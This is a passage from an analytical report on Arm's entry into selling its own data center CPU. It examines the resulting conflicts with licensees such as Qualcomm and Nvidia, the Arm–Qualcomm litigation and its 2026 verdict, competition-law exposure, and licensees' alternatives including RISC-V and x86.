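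Arm's costs fit the hopeful version of the model better, because its first chips are expensive to make and it has reason to leave many sales to licensees for now. As those costs fall, Arm will move towards the version in which the retailer loses. Arm has not announced a royalty cut since it launched the chip.

### How Intel kept its partners investing

Intel once had a similar problem with companies that made other PC parts. It needed them to invest in new products, because better parts made people want newer processors, but they feared Intel would enter their markets and take the profits. *Platform Owner Entry and Innovation in Complementary Markets* (Gawer and Henderson, 2007) draws on interviews inside Intel to examine how the company handled this.

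Intel entered some of these markets, including motherboards and the chips that connect a processor to the rest of the computer. It knew it lacked the skills to make everything itself, so it also tried to persuade other companies to invest. It gave away some of the technology they needed and helped set common standards for connecting devices. A separate research group, Intel Architecture Labs, worked to grow the whole PC market and did not have to profit from the products it promoted. This separation made Intel's promises easier to believe than those from a division that sold competing parts.

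Arm has a similar reason to encourage its licensees. They make many more kinds of chips than Arm could, and each company that adopts Arm-based servers gives programmers another reason to support those servers. Arm's IP business provides most of the operating profit even in its targets for FY2031. Arm also publishes tools and helps with software that any Arm-based chip can use.

The comparison with Intel is weaker where Arm and its licensees sell the same kind of product. Someone who bought a cheap motherboard still needed a processor, often from Intel, but a data center that buys a Vera or a C1000 does not need an AGI CPU for the same job. Intel's partners could also expect Intel to protect its much larger processor business, whereas Arm's IP business will account for a shrinking share of its profit if the chip plan works. Arm's licensees have less reason than Intel's partners did to rely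 on self-interest alone, so a separate organization with clear rules would matter more to them.

### Whether the market is large enough for everyone

When Ross Seymore asked about Nvidia in March, Haas answered that there was room for "multiple players". He argued that the market had to be huge if people were already worrying about a conflict between two products that hadn't existed a month earlier.

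The demand figures support him so far. Nvidia alone now expects nearly $20 billion in a single fiscal year, not far below the $24 billion that Child gave in March for the whole market. Either the market has grown much faster than Arm expected or the two companies count different things. If the market reaches even $100 billion by FY2031, Arm's $15 billion and another $20 billion for Nvidia would leave $65 billion for everyone else.

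Arm and a licensee can still come into conflict when they enter the same market at the same time. OpenAI, Oracle and Meta each have limited power and space, so an AGI CPU in one of their racks takes a place that a licensee's chip could have filled. The market is growing fast enough that the licensee can probably sell that chip to someone else, but it may still mind losing a large, well-known customer to its own supplier.

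While supply is short, licensees can sell almost everything they make, so losing a customer barely reduces their sales. They would lose more if Arm took wafers, substrates or memory that would otherwise have gone to them. Haas said in July that the supply of all these parts was "very, very, very tight", which makes such a loss more likely than his answer in March suggested.

The AGI CPU threatens Nvidia least. Nvidia earned $107.6 billion from data centers in the quarter that ended in October, so its suppliers have far more reason to protect its orders than Arm's. According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia is on track to deliver four million Vera processors in its current fiscal year. The most optimistic forecast for the AGI CPU amounts to one million chips over two years, assuming a price of $2,000 each. Smaller chip sellers, including Ampere, have less influence over suppliers, and Arm's entry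 could affect them more.

Child expects supply to loosen at about the time C1000 production starts, so Qualcomm will enter a changing market. If capacity grows faster than demand, sellers will have to compete on price, and each order Arm wins could leave a licensee with unsold chips. Haas's answer is reasonable for the next year or two, but Arm will also have the fewest chips to sell during that time.

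### Whether Arm might enter phones, PCs and cars

When Kevin Cassidy of Rosenblatt Securities asked in March whether Arm might also make chips for personal devices and other equipment outside data centers, Haas said it "could be a good idea" but added that Arm was talking only about that day's announcement. In July he told analysts that customers could use Arm's technology "through IP, compute subsystems or silicon", right after discussing the cloud, PCs and machines such as robots. Neither remark is a product plan, but Haas has had chances to rule out these markets and has not done so.

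Phone chip makers would lose the most if Arm sold phone chips. Phones don't use x86 processors, so Arm's chip would almost always replace a licensee's Arm-based chip. But phone chip makers probably face the least risk in the near term, because phone makers also want a modem, which Qualcomm and MediaTek have spent decades developing, and Apple designs its own processors.

Selling phone chips would also put a large amount of royalty income at risk. If phones' main processors supplied 46% of royalties in FY2026, as they did the year before, they earned Arm about $1.2 billion, nearly all of it gross profit. At a 40% gross margin, Arm would have to sell $3 billion of phone chips to match that profit. It can increase its income from phones with less risk by persuading more licensees to use compute subsystems.

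PC chip makers have more reason to expect competition from Arm. Arm-based machines make up only about 20% of global PC shipments, according to 凤凰网, so Arm could take most of its sales from x86, as it hopes to do in data centers. It already licenses CPU and graphics designs that a PC chip needs. But Qualcomm sells its Snapdragon chips to PC makers, and Nvidia has just built RTX Spark from an Arm subsystem. A rival chip from Arm would discourage both companies while they are helping Arm gain share from Intel and AMD. If Arm waited, it could collect royalties while they take the risk of opening up the market.

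The most concrete hint comes from the car business, where ECARX, a maker of in-car computing systems, signed a memorandum of understanding with Arm to explore and develop high-performance AI computing platforms for vehicles and other industries. Such a memorandum is usually a statement of intent, and a "platform" could be a licensed subsystem, a chiplet or a finished chip. Car makers would expect Arm to supply and support a chip for ten years or more and to meet strict safety rules. That would be a heavy commitment for a company that has yet to deliver its first server processor in volume.

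Accelerator makers may have to worry sooner than any of these companies, because Arm is doing accelerator work for SoftBank. If Arm sold an accelerator, Rebellions and Positron would have to decide, as Qualcomm does with CPUs, whether to keep building their systems around a supplier that also sells a competing chip.

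## What the Qualcomm dispute and competition law say about Arm's duties

A licensee that believes Arm has treated it unfairly can sue under its contract or complain to a competition authority. Qualcomm has done both. It has won two jury verdicts, one protecting its right to use its own cores and the other awarding it $2. It has also complained to authorities in the United States, Europe and South Korea, none of which is known to have formally accused Arm of breaking the law.

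### Arm's suit over Nuvia's cores

The start-up Nuvia designed its own cores under an architecture licence from Arm. Qualcomm already had an architecture licence when it bought Nuvia in 2021, and it used Nuvia's work in its Oryon cores. Arm argued that Qualcomm could not use Nuvia's licence after the purchase and needed a new one, according to Tom's Hardware's *US FTC reportedly launches antitrust probe into Arm*. Qualcomm replied that its existing licence covered the cores.

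The disagreement was probably partly about money. If Qualcomm had needed Arm's permission to use Nuvia's designs, Arm could have asked for a higher royalty. Haas had already complained about the terms of Qualcomm's old contract.

Arm sued Qualcomm in a federal court in Delaware in August 2022. It asked the court to make Qualcomm stop using, and destroy, all technology developed under Nuvia's licence, which Arm said included the Oryon cores. Qualcomm asked the court to declare that its own licence covered the cores. Qualcomm (2026) set out each step of the litigation in its quarterly report for April to June.

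On 22 October 2024, eight weeks before the trial, Arm threatened to end Qualcomm's architecture licence as well. It accused Qualcomm of marketing chips based on Nuvia's work, of asking Arm to help verify more of them, and of suing Arm. Arm gave Qualcomm 60 days, until 21 December, to put this right. Losing the licence would have affected more than Nuvia's designs, because Qualcomm needs it for any core it designs that runs Arm's instruction set.

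The jury heard three days of evidence and deliberated for ten hours, according to *Qualcomm Wins Jury Verdict Defeating Arm Chip Licensing Claims*, an account by Qualcomm's lawyers at Paul, Weiss. It reached its verdict on 20 December, one day before Arm's deadline.

| Question | Jury, December 2024 | Judge, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Did Qualcomm break Nuvia's licence? | No | Upheld the jury's answer |
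| Does Qualcomm's own licence cover its processors that include Nuvia's designs? | Yes | Upheld the jury's answer |
| Did Nuvia break its licence? | Could not agree | Ruled for Nuvia |

The jury agreed on two of the three questions, and those two decided whether Qualcomm could keep selling its chips. News reports often simplify this result. For example, Dunya News' *Qualcomm, Arm head to court again in high-stakes contract dispute* (2026) describes the trial as ending without a verdict.

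Arm withdrew its threat in January 2025. It told Qualcomm it had no current plan to end the license but reserved its rights while the litigation continued. It also asked Judge Maryellen Noreika to throw out the two findings it had lost, as Reuters' *Arm plans to appeal final ruling in Qualcomm dispute* (2025) reported. The judge refused and decided the remaining question in Nuvia's favor as a matter of law. A judge can do that only when no reasonable jury could find for the other side, so the ruling was worse for Arm than if a second jury had deadlocked.

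Qualcomm (2025) called the judgment a complete victory. Arm appealed the next day, and the appeal was still pending when Qualcomm published its quarterly report in July 2026. If Arm wins, it may be able to ask again for the destruction of Oryon, which Qualcomm also plans to use in its server chip.

Other licensees should be careful about relying on the judgment. It concerned two particular contracts, and Arm can write new ones that say more clearly what happens when one licensee buys another.

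### Qualcomm's suit against Arm

Qualcomm filed its own suit in April 2024, before Arm threatened to end the licence, and added to it as the dispute went on:

- In April 2024 it alleged that Arm had failed to supply things the architecture licence entitled it to.
- In December 2024 it added that Arm had improperly tried to end the licence and had improperly publicised the attempt.
- In June 2025 it added that Arm had failed to offer licences at commercially reasonable prices under a separate agreement covering Arm's own cores.
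- In March 2026, days after Arm launched the AGI CPU, it added that Arm had failed to negotiate certain licence terms in good faith. Arm tried to have the amended complaint struck out, but the judge refused in July.

The missing items included tools for testing processors. A company that designs its own core must make sure it follows Arm's instruction set exactly. If one instruction gives a slightly different result from the one Arm specifies, a program that runs well on other Arm-based chips may crash. Licensees check for such errors with the Arm Compliance Kit, a set of tests that Arm supplies. Qualcomm accused Arm of deliberately withholding these tools, along with software patches, Tom's Hardware reported after the trial. Without the tools, a licensee may have to delay a chip or risk selling one with an undiscovered fault.

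Under its architecture licence, Qualcomm can design a core without Arm but still needs Arm's help to check it. The licence's lower royalty can make this weakness easy to overlook.

Qualcomm also accused Arm of causing harm by leaking the October 2024 threat to the media while Qualcomm was negotiating a chip deal with Meta. A company that plans its data centers years ahead would hesitate to choose a processor if the seller might soon lose the right to make it.

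Arm denied breaking the contract. It said the chip deals Qualcomm claimed to have lost were speculative, and argued that Qualcomm could not claim damages for a leak because Qualcomm had itself leaked confidential details of antitrust investigations into Arm. According to EconoTimes' *Qualcomm Wins Two Claims Against Arm, but Jury Awards Just $2* (2026), Arm also said Qualcomm had not proved any significant financial harm.

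### The October 2026 verdict

After a five-day trial in Wilmington, the jury found on 13 October that Arm had broken the architecture licence and intentionally interfered with Qualcomm's business relationship with Meta. It awarded Qualcomm $1 on each claim and, according to EconoTimes, rejected Qualcomm's other four claims. Both companies declared victory.

Juries award nominal sums like these when a company proves that the other side broke a duty but not how much the breach cost it. The jury therefore seems to have accepted much of Qualcomm's account of Arm's conduct, but also much of Arm's account of the damage.

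Qualcomm had also accused Arm at the trial of refusing to offer commercially reasonable licence terms. That accusation apparently failed, since neither of the two successful claims was about prices. The verdict therefore supports other licensees in holding Arm to what it has already promised, but does not help them against higher royalties.

Accounts of the second finding differ slightly. Law360's *Qualcomm Secures $2 In License Breach, Interference Trial* describes interference in Qualcomm's economic relationship with Meta, while Design & Reuse's *Qualcomm Wins Key Claims Against Arm, but Damages Total Just $2* describes interference in the sale of Oryon processors. Both can be right if the Meta deal involved Oryon. The finding probably rests on the leak, since Qualcomm linked that act most directly to Meta.

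### Whether Qualcomm can stop paying royalties

The largest sum in the case is still undecided. Qualcomm reads a provision in its contract as letting it stop paying royalties for up to five years because of Arm's breach. Dunya News reported before the trial that the royalties could be worth billions of dollars and that the judge was considering striking the provision. The judge had not decided by 22 October, according to Design & Reuse, and no later ruling is known.

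Qualcomm's payments to Arm are not public. Qualcomm's chip division had revenue of $28.2 billion in the nine months to June 2026, an annual rate of about $37.6 billion, though this includes radio parts and other products that may earn Arm little. The table assumes three possible payments. The last column shows how many AGI CPUs Arm would have to sell each year, at a 40% gross margin, to replace the lost money.

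| Assumed royalties per year | Total over five years | Share of Arm's FY2026 royalties | AGI CPU sales needed per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 million | $1 billion | 8% | $0.5 billion |
| $400 million | $2 billion | 15% | $1.0 billion |
| $600 million | $3 billion | 23% | $1.5 billion |

A total in the billions implies at least $400 million a year. At that rate, Arm would need about half of the highest chip sales it can expect in FY2028 to make up for Qualcomm's missing royalties. A full-length suspension starting in early 2027 would last past FY2031, the year covered by Arm's $15 billion forecast, and nearly until Qualcomm's contract ends in 2033.

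The judge's reasons for doubting the provision are not public, but one likely problem is that American courts generally refuse to enforce penalties in contracts. A contract can set the damages for a breach in advance, as long as the amount is a reasonable estimate of the harm. The $2 verdict may help Arm, because billions of dollars look out of proportion to a loss the jury valued at almost nothing.

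Qualcomm can reasonably answer that companies agree on such terms partly because some losses are hard to prove. If Arm supplies a test kit late, nobody can say exactly how many chips Qualcomm would have sold had the kit arrived on time. The jury's $2 figure could therefore show why Qualcomm needed the provision. If the judge strikes it anyway, Qualcomm may receive less in damages.

This decision matters more to other licensees than the verdict does. Arm can afford to break a contract if the cost is $2 and some legal fees, and few licensees could pay for a dispute that has lasted four years. A credible threat to stop royalties would give Arm a much stronger reason to supply its tools on time. But it would protect only companies whose contracts have a similar provision, and Qualcomm negotiated its contract long before Arm sold chips.

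### Whether Arm negotiated in good faith

The judge also has to decide, without a jury, whether Arm negotiated in good faith over the next version of its technology. An architecture licence loses value if it covers only old versions of the instruction set, because programmers eventually write software for newer ones. Arm could honour its existing contract with Qualcomm until 2033 and still weaken Qualcomm as a competitor by charging too much for the next version or delaying the talks.

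A duty to negotiate in good faith usually requires the parties to bargain honestly, but not to reach an agreement. Arm could ask for a high price if it had a genuine business reason. Its position would be weaker if the evidence showed that it had never intended to reach a deal. A ruling against Arm would depend on the promises in Qualcomm's contract, so a licensee without similar promises could not simply rely on that ruling.

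This is the claim in the suit most closely connected to Arm's move into chips, because the negotiations concern what Qualcomm will be able to design once Arm is its competitor. The withheld tools and the leak date from 2024 or earlier.

### What the verdict shows about the AGI CPU

Meta, the customer in the interference claim, later became the AGI CPU's lead partner. But the jury did not have to find that Arm leaked the threat in order to take Meta's business from Qualcomm. In American law, a company generally interferes intentionally if it means to disrupt a relationship or knows that its actions are almost certain to do so.

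Some evidence suggests a commercial motive. By October 2024 Arm had been exploring the chip business for more than a year, and four months later the Financial Times reported that Arm had secured Meta as a customer. Arm must have been talking to Meta at about the same time as Qualcomm was.

Arm also had a simpler reason to publicise the threat, since the Nuvia trial was eight weeks away and worried customers would press Qualcomm to settle. Two of the three complaints in Arm's notice concerned Nuvia's designs, and the third was that Qualcomm had sued Arm over Qualcomm's own licence. Arm may have had both motives, but these disputes would explain the leak even if Arm had never planned to sell a chip.

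The verdict also does not establish that Meta chose Arm because of the leak. Qualcomm won only $1 on this claim, so it did not prove a measurable loss. Meta agreed in June 2026 to buy Qualcomm's server CPUs, so the leak did not end the relationship, though it may have delayed or changed a deal.

The verdict does not restrict sales of the AGI CPU. It is perhaps more worrying for licensees that Arm broke its contract with one of its largest customers when it had no chip on sale, and selling chips now gives it another reason to do so. But Arm and Qualcomm were already fighting over Nuvia, and there is no comparable finding for a licensee on good terms with Arm.

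### The case against Nvidia's purchase of Arm

In December 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law alongside the Justice Department, sued to stop Nvidia from buying Arm. Nvidia's competitors needed Arm's technology to make their own chips. The FTC argued that if Nvidia owned that technology, it could refuse them a licence, offer worse terms or provide less support, and then sell more of its own chips.

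The FTC named three markets where it expected this to happen: driver-assistance chips for cars, advanced networking chips for data centers, and Arm-based CPUs for cloud companies. The AGI CPU competes in the last of these. The FTC also worried that Nvidia would see the confidential plans its competitors had to share with Arm, and that Arm would stop working on designs that did not suit Nvidia.

No court tested these arguments, because Nvidia and Arm gave up the deal in February 2022. Most of them still make sense if Arm takes Nvidia's place as the chip seller.

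| Concern in 2021 | How far it applies to Arm selling its own chips |
|---|---|
| The owner controls technology its competitors need | Fully. Arm controls the same technology. |
| The owner gains more from its own chips than it loses in royalties | Partly. Arm had no chip sales in FY2026, but each chip will earn several times a royalty. |
| The owner sees competitors' plans | Fully. Arm already receives them, and its chip team could use them. |
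| Arm stops developing designs that do not suit the owner | Partly. Arm needs good designs for its own chip, but may neglect those that only help competitors. |

Arm's incentive is weaker than Nvidia's was, at least for now. Nvidia was already a large chip seller, and Arm's royalties would have been a small part of the combined company's revenue. Arm still earns almost all its money from licensees. If its forecasts are right, chips will supply most of its revenue by FY2031, and its position will look much more like the one the FTC described.

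### Why the absence of a merger matters

American merger law lets the FTC block a purchase that may substantially reduce competition, before anyone has done anything wrong. That power doesn't apply when a company designs and sells its own product. To act against Arm, the FTC would normally have to show that the company has monopoly power, or is dangerously close to getting it, and is using improper methods to exclude competitors.

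A new company's entry into a market is usually good for competition in itself. The AGI CPU gives buyers another alternative to Intel and AMD, and AMD's Forrest Norrod welcomed it, saying such competition "keeps us on our toes". Free Malaysia Today's *Arm Holdings to face US antitrust probe over chip tech* (2026) reports that dozens of companies, including Google and Amazon, welcomed Arm's plans. But AMD, Google and Amazon have less to fear than companies that sell Arm-based server CPUs to others, as Nvidia and Ampere do and Qualcomm plans to.

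Monopoly power would also be harder to prove in servers than in phones, because data centers can buy x86 chips instead. Even if Arm meets its target, its own chips will make up only about 15% of data center CPU sales in FY2031. The FTC would therefore probably define the market as licences for processor technology, or as Arm-based CPUs only. It limited the market to Arm-based CPUs in 2021, and Arm would certainly argue that this definition is too narrow.

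### The investigations so far

Qualcomm has taken its case to at least three authorities.

| Authority | Qualcomm's role | What the authority has done | Last reported position |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Federal Trade Commission | Presented its case to the FTC | Notified Arm in early 2026 and told it to keep documents | Investigating in May 2026 |
| European Commission | Filed a complaint in 2024 | Looked into Arm's practices | No formal charges known |
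| Korea Fair Trade Commission | Presented its case to the authority | Inspected Arm's Seoul office without warning in November 2025 | No decision known |

According to unnamed people familiar with the investigation, cited in Bloomberg Law's *Arm Is Said to Face US Antitrust Probe Over Chip Technology* (2026), the FTC wants to find out whether Arm will refuse licences for CPU designs, or lower their quality, while it expands its own chip business. That concern is very close to the theory of 2021. The FTC declined to comment. An order to keep documents is an early step, and many investigations end without a case.

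The investigation may not have been a response to the AGI CPU, although Tom's Hardware presents it as one. The FTC contacted Arm "earlier this year", which could have been before or after the launch in March. Qualcomm had already complained in Europe in 2024, accusing Arm of trying to restrict access to licences and of withholding key technology. It made similar accusations in court.

Arm publicly called Qualcomm's allegation a "desperate and underhanded attempt" to gain leverage in their commercial dispute. Qualcomm has an obvious interest in the outcome, and no other licensee has publicly joined its complaints. Some may not want to anger a supplier they depend on, and others may have no complaint. The report did not alarm investors either, with Arm's shares falling less than 1% afterward.

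### What competition law could require of Arm

American courts rarely force a company to do business with its competitors. The best-known exception is *Aspen Skiing* (1985), in which the owner of three ski mountains ended a joint ski pass with the owner of a fourth, then refused to sell that competitor lift tickets even at full price. The Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the larger company, partly because it had given up profitable business to hurt a smaller competitor. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the court described *Aspen Skiing* as at or near the limit of antitrust liability.

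Arm could come close to that limit if it suddenly stopped licensing a company that had paid royalties for decades and was willing to keep paying. A higher royalty at renewal would be much harder to challenge. Arm could also cite Qualcomm's own 2020 win against the FTC, in which a federal appeals court ruled that competition law did not require Qualcomm to license its patents to competing chip makers.

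European law is stricter with dominant companies. In a case about Google's Android Auto, the EU's highest court ruled in February 2025 that refusing to make a platform work with another company's app can be illegal even if the app could survive without the platform. This applies when the owner built the platform for other companies to use as well. Arm is a natural comparison because it has offered its instruction set to other companies for more than three decades. But licensing an instruction set to a competitor is a much bigger demand than letting an app run on a car's screen, and the European Commission would have to persuade the courts that the same rule applies.

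Arm may face the most competition-law risk in South Korea. The country's competition authority fined Qualcomm about 1.03 trillion won in 2016, partly for refusing to license patents to competing chip makers, a practice the American court allowed. South Korea's Supreme Court upheld the fine in 2023.

Licensees might also complain of a margin squeeze, in which a supplier charges its competitors so much, and prices its own product so low, that they cannot make a profit. European law treats this as an abuse in its own right, while American law generally does not. Arm's royalties are too small to cause a squeeze easily. Suppose Arm and a licensee each pay $1,200 to make a chip, and the licensee owes a 10% royalty. If Arm cut its price to about $1,333, a licensee matching that price would only cover its manufacturing cost after paying the royalty, and Arm's own gross margin would be 10%. The licensee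 would start losing money at a somewhat higher price because it also has to pay for the design, but Arm expects margins of 30% to 40% on its first chips, well above 10%.

A competition case over withheld tools is more realistic, and there is an American precedent. In 1998 the FTC accused Intel of cutting off technical information to three customers, Digital Equipment, Compaq and Intergraph, because they were in patent disputes with it. Intel settled the following year and agreed that for ten years it would not withhold such information because of a patent dispute, unless the customer tried to block sales of Intel's processors.

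A similar order would require Arm to keep supplying test kits and patches to a licensee that was suing it. It would address the complaint about tools on which Qualcomm won in October, and it could cover licensees with weaker contracts than Qualcomm's. Arm would still be free to sell the AGI CPU and to ask for a higher royalty when a licence came up for renewal.

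## How a licensee could reduce its dependence on Arm

A licensee that wants to depend less on Arm can bargain for better terms, design its own cores, move products to RISC-V or go back to x86. Bargaining takes little effort, but the licensee still uses Arm's technology. Leaving Arm takes years and makes most sense for products whose software the licensee controls. No licensee is known to have begun moving a product because of the AGI CPU.

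Arm warned shareholders in its fiscal 2026 annual report that customers who see a conflict of interest might demand better terms, turn to other instruction sets or develop their own. The table shows what each option involves for a company that now pays a 5% royalty on a $1,000 chip.

| Option | Change to the chip | Work on software | Time before it takes effect | What Arm stops earning per chip |
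|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bargain harder | None | None | Until the contract comes up for renewal | $10 for each percentage point off the rate |
| Own cores under an architecture licence | The licensee's core replaces Arm's | Existing programs run, with some retuning | About three to six years | Part of the $50 |
| RISC-V | A core with a different instruction set | Recompile everything and rewrite some of it | Two to three years with a ready-made core, often longer for the software | Up to $50 |
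| x86 | A processor bought from Intel or AMD | Recompile, often from existing x86 versions | Months | All $50 |

### Bargaining at renewal

Arm has little reason to lower a royalty unless it believes the licensee might leave. Suppose a company sells $2 billion of chips a year from one product line. At a 5% royalty, it will pay Arm $500 million over five years. Moving the line to RISC-V might cost $300 million for new designs and software, plus $100 million over the same period for cores from another supplier. To match that $400 million total and keep the customer, Arm would have to cut its rate to about 4%. A licensee can therefore recover some of the cost of hiring RISC-V engineers through a lower Arm royalty, even if it never sells a RISC-V chip.

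Other terms may matter more than the royalty rate now that Arm sells chips. A licensee could ask for a longer contract, firm delivery dates for test tools, or a right to suspend royalties like the one Qualcomm says it has.

Some of Arm's licences have no end date, according to its annual report. A company with such a licence can keep making chips with an older core if talks with Arm fail. An older core may be good enough for a washing machine, but a maker of expensive phone chips needs new cores almost every year.

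### What a fixed royalty rate guarantees

In March 2026, Child told investors that contracts already set the rates for 70% of the royalties Arm forecasts for FY2027 to FY2031. The share varies by market.

| Source of royalties | Share with rates already set |
|---|---|
| Data centers and networking | 85% |
| Phones, consumer electronics and connected devices | 65% |
| Cars and robots | 95% |
| All markets, FY2027 to FY2031 | 70% |
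| All markets, FY2031 alone | About 60% |

Coverage is lower for phones and similar devices because companies redesign those chips often. Over the next few years, phone chip makers will therefore be able to bargain over a larger share of their royalties than makers of data center or car chips.

If royalties grow by 20% a year, as Child expects, they will total about $23 billion over the five years, and the rates for about $7 billion of that are still open. The open part would be about $2.6 billion in FY2031, so if licensees got 10% off every open rate, Arm would lose about $260 million that year.

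A licensee with a fixed royalty rate can still owe Arm less by selling fewer Arm-based chips. If it sells 10 million chips at $100 each and pays 5%, it owes Arm $50 million. If it moves 4 million of them to RISC-V, it owes $30 million and has kept to its contract. The 70% figure shows how far Arm is protected against lower rates, not lower volumes.

Some licensees promise to pay Arm a minimum amount, but Arm counts this as licence revenue, so it is probably not part of the forecast Child described. Arm also excludes future royalties when it reports how much revenue it has yet to earn under signed contracts.

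Qualcomm's agreement with Arm runs to 2033, according to Dunya News, so Qualcomm has years to develop alternatives while keeping its present rights. It could start shipping fewer Arm-based chips well before the agreement ends. Child is confident that existing customers will want Arm's next designs and expects them to supply almost all of the royalties whose rates are still open in FY2031. The forecast is reasonable, but the contracts do not guarantee it.

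### Designing its own cores

A company with an architecture licence can replace Arm's core with its own and keep all its software, because the instruction set stays the same. Programmers may still want to retune demanding programs for the new core.

Designing a custom core is slow even for an experienced team. Qualcomm completed its purchase of Nuvia in March 2021, and the first PCs with Oryon cores went on sale in June 2024. A company that starts from nothing should expect four to six years, since the core can take two to three years and the chip around it another two to three.

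The saving depends on rates that Arm does not publish. If an architecture licence cost 2.5% of chip sales instead of 5%, a company selling $5 billion of chips a year would save $125 million. That would pay for about 300 engineers at $400,000 each, so this option suits only the largest licensees. A company with the same sales paying 10% for a compute subsystem would save $375 million, but it would have to do much more of the design work itself.

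An architecture licence can last from three to 20 years and, according to Arm's annual report, covers new versions of the instruction set released during that time. A long licence protects a company well against Arm holding back its own core designs, but the company still pays royalties and needs Arm's help to test its cores. It also has to persuade Arm to grant the licence, so Qualcomm and Nvidia, which already have one, are in a better position than companies that license only cores.

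### Moving products to RISC-V

RISC-V is a free instruction set, but a chip also needs a core that runs it. A licensee can design its own core or license one from a company such as SiFive, in which case it pays that company instead of Arm for the core. If the chip still contains an Arm graphics processor, the licensee also continues to pay Arm part of the royalty.

Recompiling a program for RISC-V may take minutes, but checking that it still works can take weeks. Programmers also have to rewrite any parts that use Arm instructions directly, which are common in video, encryption and database software. If another company owns the program, the licensee has to wait for that company to release a RISC-V version or run the Arm version through a translator, which usually makes it slower.

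The easiest products to move away from Arm are small controllers inside larger chips, because they run only the chip maker's own software. Briefly's *Qualcomm takes RISC on Arm alternative with Ventana buy* reports that Qualcomm has used RISC-V controllers in its phone chips since the Snapdragon 865 of 2019, and that Qualcomm and Google began working on RISC-V chips for wearable devices in 2023. Arm loses little money on each controller, but such projects give a licensee's engineers experience they can use on larger cores.

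A phone's main processor would be much harder to replace. Even if Qualcomm had a fast RISC-V core ready, Google would still have to support it in Android, and the makers of games and other apps containing Arm code would have to release new versions. Phone makers would not want the chip until most of this work was finished.

### How ready RISC-V is for servers

Server software companies want to publish one version of a program that runs on every manufacturer's chips. This was difficult with RISC-V because designers could choose which optional features to include. In October 2024 the organisation that maintains RISC-V approved a standard set of features, called RVA23, for processors that run full operating systems.

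Developers can now do the rest of the work on RISC-V servers. SiFive introduced one called BigSky in August 2026. It has 32 of SiFive's P870 cores and 256 GB of memory, and runs versions of Linux meant for businesses, according to *SiFive Drives RISC-V Into The Data Center With BigSky Server Platform* (Lilly, 2026). *SiFive BigSky brings RISC-V into data centers with CUDA, Nvidia links* (Li, 2026) describes it as a development system that hyperscalers, software companies and chip designers can use to adapt and tune their programs. A company would not normally buy it to run a whole data center.

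BigSky supports CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its accelerators. SiFive is also working with AMD on ROCm, AMD's equivalent, according to Design & Reuse's *SiFive and AMD Collaborate to Optimize AMD ROCm on RISC-V Datacenter Servers*. This support could make RISC-V usable in head nodes before it is ready for general cloud servers, because the operator of an AI system controls most of the software that runs on its head nodes.

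The accelerator maker NextSilicon is developing a RISC-V server processor with a core called Arbel. It originally designed Arbel as the head node for its own Maverick-3 accelerators, according to ServerNews' *NextSilicon готовит 128-ядерные серверные RISC-V-процессоры для ИИ и НРС* (2026). The core is a large, ambitious design that can handle ten instructions at once. Voltgrid News' *NextSilicon Arbel RISC-V Test Chip Hits 2.5 GHz; 64-Core Part Due 2028* (2026) reported that a test chip ran at 2.5 GHz at a supercomputing conference in November. NextSilicon plans a 64-core product for early 2028 that runs at 3.4 GHz, a clock speed 36% higher than the test chip's.

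| | SiFive BigSky | NextSilicon's planned processor | Arm AGI CPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cores | 32 | 64 | Up to 136 |
| Purpose | Developing software | AI and scientific computing | General data center work |
| Availability | Introduced in August 2026 | Planned for early 2028 | Deliveries planned for January to March 2027 |

These figures do not show how much work each core can do. NextSilicon's performance claims are its own estimates, and no known independent test compares either RISC-V design with a current Arm server core such as the Neoverse V3. Even if Arbel's cores are as fast as Arm's, the processor will arrive about a year after the AGI CPU and have less than half as many cores. A licensee can start preparing its software now, but it could hardly replace large numbers of Arm-based servers before the end of the decade.

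### RISC-V companies that Arm's customers have bought

Meta, the AGI CPU's lead partner, and Qualcomm, a competitor, both bought RISC-V companies before Arm launched the chip.

Meta agreed to buy Rivos in autumn 2025, according to Latham & Watkins (2025), a law firm that worked on the deal. Converge Digest's *Meta Acquires Rivos for RISC-V and AI Acceleration* reports that Lip-Bu Tan, who now runs Intel, helped found Rivos in 2021 and saw RISC-V as an alternative to paying Arm royalties. Rivos later turned to accelerators. Dastin and Hu report that Meta was already one of its biggest customers. Bloomberg's *Meta Is Said to Acquire Chips Startup Rivos to Push AI Effort* (2025) links the purchase to Meta's own AI chips and the billions it spends on GPUs each year, so saving on Arm royalties was probably not the main purpose.

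In December 2025, Qualcomm bought Ventana, which was developing RISC-V server processors, according to CRN Asia's *Qualcomm acquires RISC-V chip designer Ventana to boost CPU efforts*. NAND Research's *Research Note* describes the deal as Qualcomm's most significant commitment to RISC-V for demanding work and says it gives the company an option beyond Arm. Tom's Hardware's *Qualcomm’s Ventana acquisition points to a long-term RISC-V strategy* predicts that RISC-V will complement Qualcomm's Arm-based chips. Qualcomm (2025) said that Ventana's team would work on both RISC-V and Oryon, so some of those engineers may now be improving Oryon cores, on which Arm collects royalties.

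Neither purchase can be a response to the March 2026 launch, but they may have been related to Arm's plans, because the press had been reporting on those plans since 2024 and Qualcomm was already suing Arm. Qualcomm did not mention Arm when it announced the Ventana deal.

The two companies' later decisions are better evidence. Although both had access to RISC-V engineers, Meta chose the AGI CPU and the C1000 for its servers, and Qualcomm is building the C1000 around its Oryon cores. Both chips use Arm's instruction set.

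The later projects at SiFive and NextSilicon give licensees more alternatives, but no licensee has announced that it will use them to replace Arm's technology. In its May letter to shareholders, Arm said that more than 50 companies supported its move into chips. It named 11 of them, including Nvidia but not Qualcomm. A company that supports the move could still work on an alternative.

### Returning to x86

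Intel and AMD do not license x86 to other chip designers the way Arm licenses its instruction set. An Arm licensee that wanted to return to x86 would normally have to buy finished processors or pay Intel or AMD to make a customised one.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft could move back to x86 quickly, since they still run many x86 servers and most server software has an x86 version. Arm would lose its whole royalty on each processor they replaced. But in the build-or-buy example with a $2,000 processor, designing a chip saved $600 compared with buying one, even after a $200 royalty to Arm. A hyperscaler that bought x86 processors at the same price would lose that saving and probably use more electricity.

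Qualcomm would have to give up the CPU designs it sells if it bought x86 processors instead. Phone chip makers have no suitable x86 product to buy. Nvidia has more choice. In September 2025, before the AGI CPU, it agreed to invest $5 billion in Intel, which will make customised x86 processors for Nvidia's data center systems. Nvidia can offer these to customers who want x86, but it has since put its Arm-based Vera into production.

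### The cost of moving cloud customers twice

Many of Amazon's cloud customers have already adapted their software to move from x86 to Graviton. If Amazon replaced Graviton with a RISC-V processor, those customers would have to recompile and test it again.

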